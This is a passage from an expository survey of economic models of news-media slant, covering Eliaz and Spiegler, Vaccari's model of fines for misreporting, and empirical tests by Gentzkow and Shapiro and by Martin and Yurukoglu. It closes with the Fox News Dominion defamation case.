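Suppose financial markets are good half of the time, and a share purchase pays off 90% of the time in a good market and 10% of the time in a bad one. Business news reports growth in every good market and in a quarter of bad ones, and investors have bought only after such reports. Their purchases have paid off 74% of the time. If the news has also misled them into believing that success depends only on their own decisions, they will conclude from this accurate record that a purchase has a 74% chance of paying off in any market, although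 the chance in a bad market is 10%.

If investors then bought in bad markets too, the record would get worse, so an outlet has to account for its audience's reaction. Eliaz and Spiegler find that a single outlet facing people with the same preferences can give them the most hope by combining this "empowering" narrative with news that always reports good developments and sometimes hides bad ones. Without false narratives, an outlet that aimed to give hope could do no better than report everything.

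When preferences differ widely, a single platform may give nobody any information. In one modelled case, some people believe that only their actions matter, and others believe that neither their actions nor circumstances do. Under competition, one group gets complete information and a true account of the causes, while the rest believe that only circumstances matter. Competition improves accuracy here, but people end up less hopeful.

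### The side effects of fines

Vaccari (2021), in *Influential News and Policy-making*, shows why counting falsehoods is a poor way to judge fines for false reporting, which seem a simple way to raise the reputational cost r in Cohen and colleagues' formula. In his model, two candidates first choose their policies, and each can try to appeal to either the voters or a media outlet with its own policy preferences. The outlet then reports on how good the candidates are, and it faces a larger penalty for a larger misstatement.

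When the penalty for misreporting is small, the outlet is so influential that both candidates adopt the policy it prefers. It then has no reason to lie about them. Voters get completely accurate news, but this is their worst outcome because both candidates offer the wrong policy. If the penalty rises a lot, the candidates' policies move apart, which gives the outlet a reason to lie. Misreporting may rise, but voters are better off because they can choose a better policy. When the penalty is very large, both candidates move towards what voters want.

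Raising penalties never harms voters in this model, but a small increase may not help them. Vaccari also finds that an incumbent government would choose weak penalties, because these lead both candidates to offer the same policy. The challenger announces a policy second and could otherwise exploit the incumbent's proposal. These results depend on candidates knowing what a powerful outlet wants and changing their policies to suit it.

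### Testing the models

The models make different predictions about competition and about the direction of slant:

| Model | What the outlet wants | What readers know | Direction of slant | Effect of competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baron | Profit, including savings on wages | That journalists may exaggerate | Towards alarming stories | Slant survives and may grow |
| Besley and Prat | Audience revenue or government favours | That outlets may have sold their silence | Omits bad news about the government | Makes silence more expensive |
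| Shapiro | To look neutral | That some journalists are captured and some claims are false | Towards "both sides" | Little change |
| Mullainathan and Shleifer | Sales | How each paper usually slants | Towards readers' beliefs | More extreme if readers disagree |
| Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005) | A reputation for accuracy | How outlets report, but not which are accurate | Towards readers' beliefs | Less slant, if owners are separate |
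| Eliaz and Spiegler | Attention, gained by offering hope | How the news is selected, but not the true causes | Towards optimism | More information |
| Vaccari | Its preferred policy | The outlet's preferences | Towards its preferred candidate | Only one outlet |

Gentzkow and Shapiro used sports predictions to test whether feedback restrains slant. Local readers presumably enjoy hearing that their team will win, but they also learn the result within days. Between 1994 and 2000, after allowing for the betting odds, the *New York Times* sports editors picked the New York Giants more often than the average team and the New York Jets less often. This lack of consistent bias toward local teams is what the reputation model predicts, and it counts against the idea that newspapers simply say what readers like to hear. Still, fans may want honest predictions about football more than honest news about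 politics.

They also measured how evenly local television stations in 58 American markets divided speaking time between George W. Bush and Al Gore before the 2000 election. Stations divided the time more evenly in markets with more news broadcasters, and each extra station reduced the measured imbalance by about a third of a standard deviation. Population and income did not explain this. But equal time is not the same as accuracy, and in Shapiro's model it can keep voters from learning anything.

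Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant*, compared newspapers' language with that of politicians. In Congress in 2005, Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. The researchers used many such phrases to build an index of how Republican or Democratic a newspaper sounded. They applied it to the news coverage of 433 daily papers, which had 74% of US daily circulation.

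Within the same market, right-leaning papers sold relatively better in Republican neighbourhoods, and left-leaning papers sold relatively worse there. On average, papers had about the slant that would maximise their own profits. Readers' politics accounted for roughly 20% of the differences in slant between papers, and ownership for about 4%, which was not statistically significant. Papers may have shaped local opinion as well as followed it, so the researchers also predicted each area's politics from its church attendance, which newspapers are unlikely to affect. The link between readers' politics and slant remained.

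Gentzkow and Shapiro conclude that neither pressure from incumbent politicians nor the tastes of reporters and editors explains much of the variation in slant among newspapers. This is strong evidence that demand matters, but weaker evidence against supply-side models in general. Besley and Prat's condition implies that a government would struggle to silence hundreds of American newspapers, so their model could be right about Peru and still predict no government capture of the press in the United States. The index also compares papers with one another and not with the truth, so it would miss a slant that all of them shared. Because both demand-side models predict slant towards readers' beliefs, we cannot tell from the newspaper data whether readers want agreement or mistake it for accuracy.

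Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, studied how slanted news affects its viewers. Fox News has different channel numbers on different American cable systems, and people watch a channel more when its number is low. The numbers were unrelated to the characteristics that predict how people vote, so they worked somewhat like a random experiment. Where a lower number led people to watch 2.5 more minutes a week, the Republican vote share among those viewers rose by 0.3 percentage points.

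Martin and Yurukoglu also found that viewers prefer channels that share their politics. Slant can therefore sustain itself by moving viewers towards the channel's position, which makes them like the channel more. Fox's effect on votes suggests that viewers did not fully correct for its slant, though some may have learned accurate information that favoured Republicans. Readers of the newspaper endorsements that Chiang and Knight studied had a much simpler bias to correct for.

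### Fox News and the 2020 election

Fox News called Arizona for Joe Biden on election night in November 2020, well before most other news organisations. The call was right, but it angered many viewers, some of whom turned to Newsmax, a smaller channel that was more sympathetic to Donald Trump's claims of fraud. Over the following weeks, Fox broadcast false claims that voting machines made by Dominion Voting Systems had helped steal the election.

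Dominion sued Fox for defamation in March 2021, seeking $1.6 billion. Internal messages that came out in the case showed hosts and executives worrying that the network had lost its audience's trust. Host Tucker Carlson wanted the network to fire a reporter who had fact-checked one of Trump's tweets about Dominion, and complained that the share price was falling. Several of the people involved privately doubted the fraud claims. In March 2023 the judge ruled that the statements about Dominion were false and left a jury to decide whether Fox had known this or recklessly ignored it. Fox settled for $787.5 million in April, just before the trial was due to open.

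As in Gentzkow and Shapiro's example, an accurate report lost an outlet its audience's trust because it contradicted what that audience believed. The case departs from their model in two ways. The truth did come out, through recounts and court rulings, but viewers who distrusted officials and other media had little reason to accept it. Competition also encouraged slant rather than reducing it, because Newsmax did not expose Fox's errors and instead offered its viewers more of what they wanted to hear. That is closer to Mullainathan and Shleifer's model. The messages cannot show whether viewers wanted comfort or sincerely thought Fox had got it wrong. Dominion's lawyers also chose which messages to emphasise, and Fox accused them of taking quotations out of context.

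The fear of losing viewers was immediate, whereas the company, not the hosts, paid the settlement more than two years later. Newsmax also settled, agreeing to pay $40 million to Smartmatic, another voting-technology company, and $67 million to Dominion in 2025. Smartmatic's $2.7 billion suit against Fox, filed in February 2021, was still pending at the end of 2025. All these claims came from companies that could argue a false statement had damaged their business. Viewers who believed the story had no such claim, and if a broadcaster alleges fraud without naming anyone, nobody may be able to sue.
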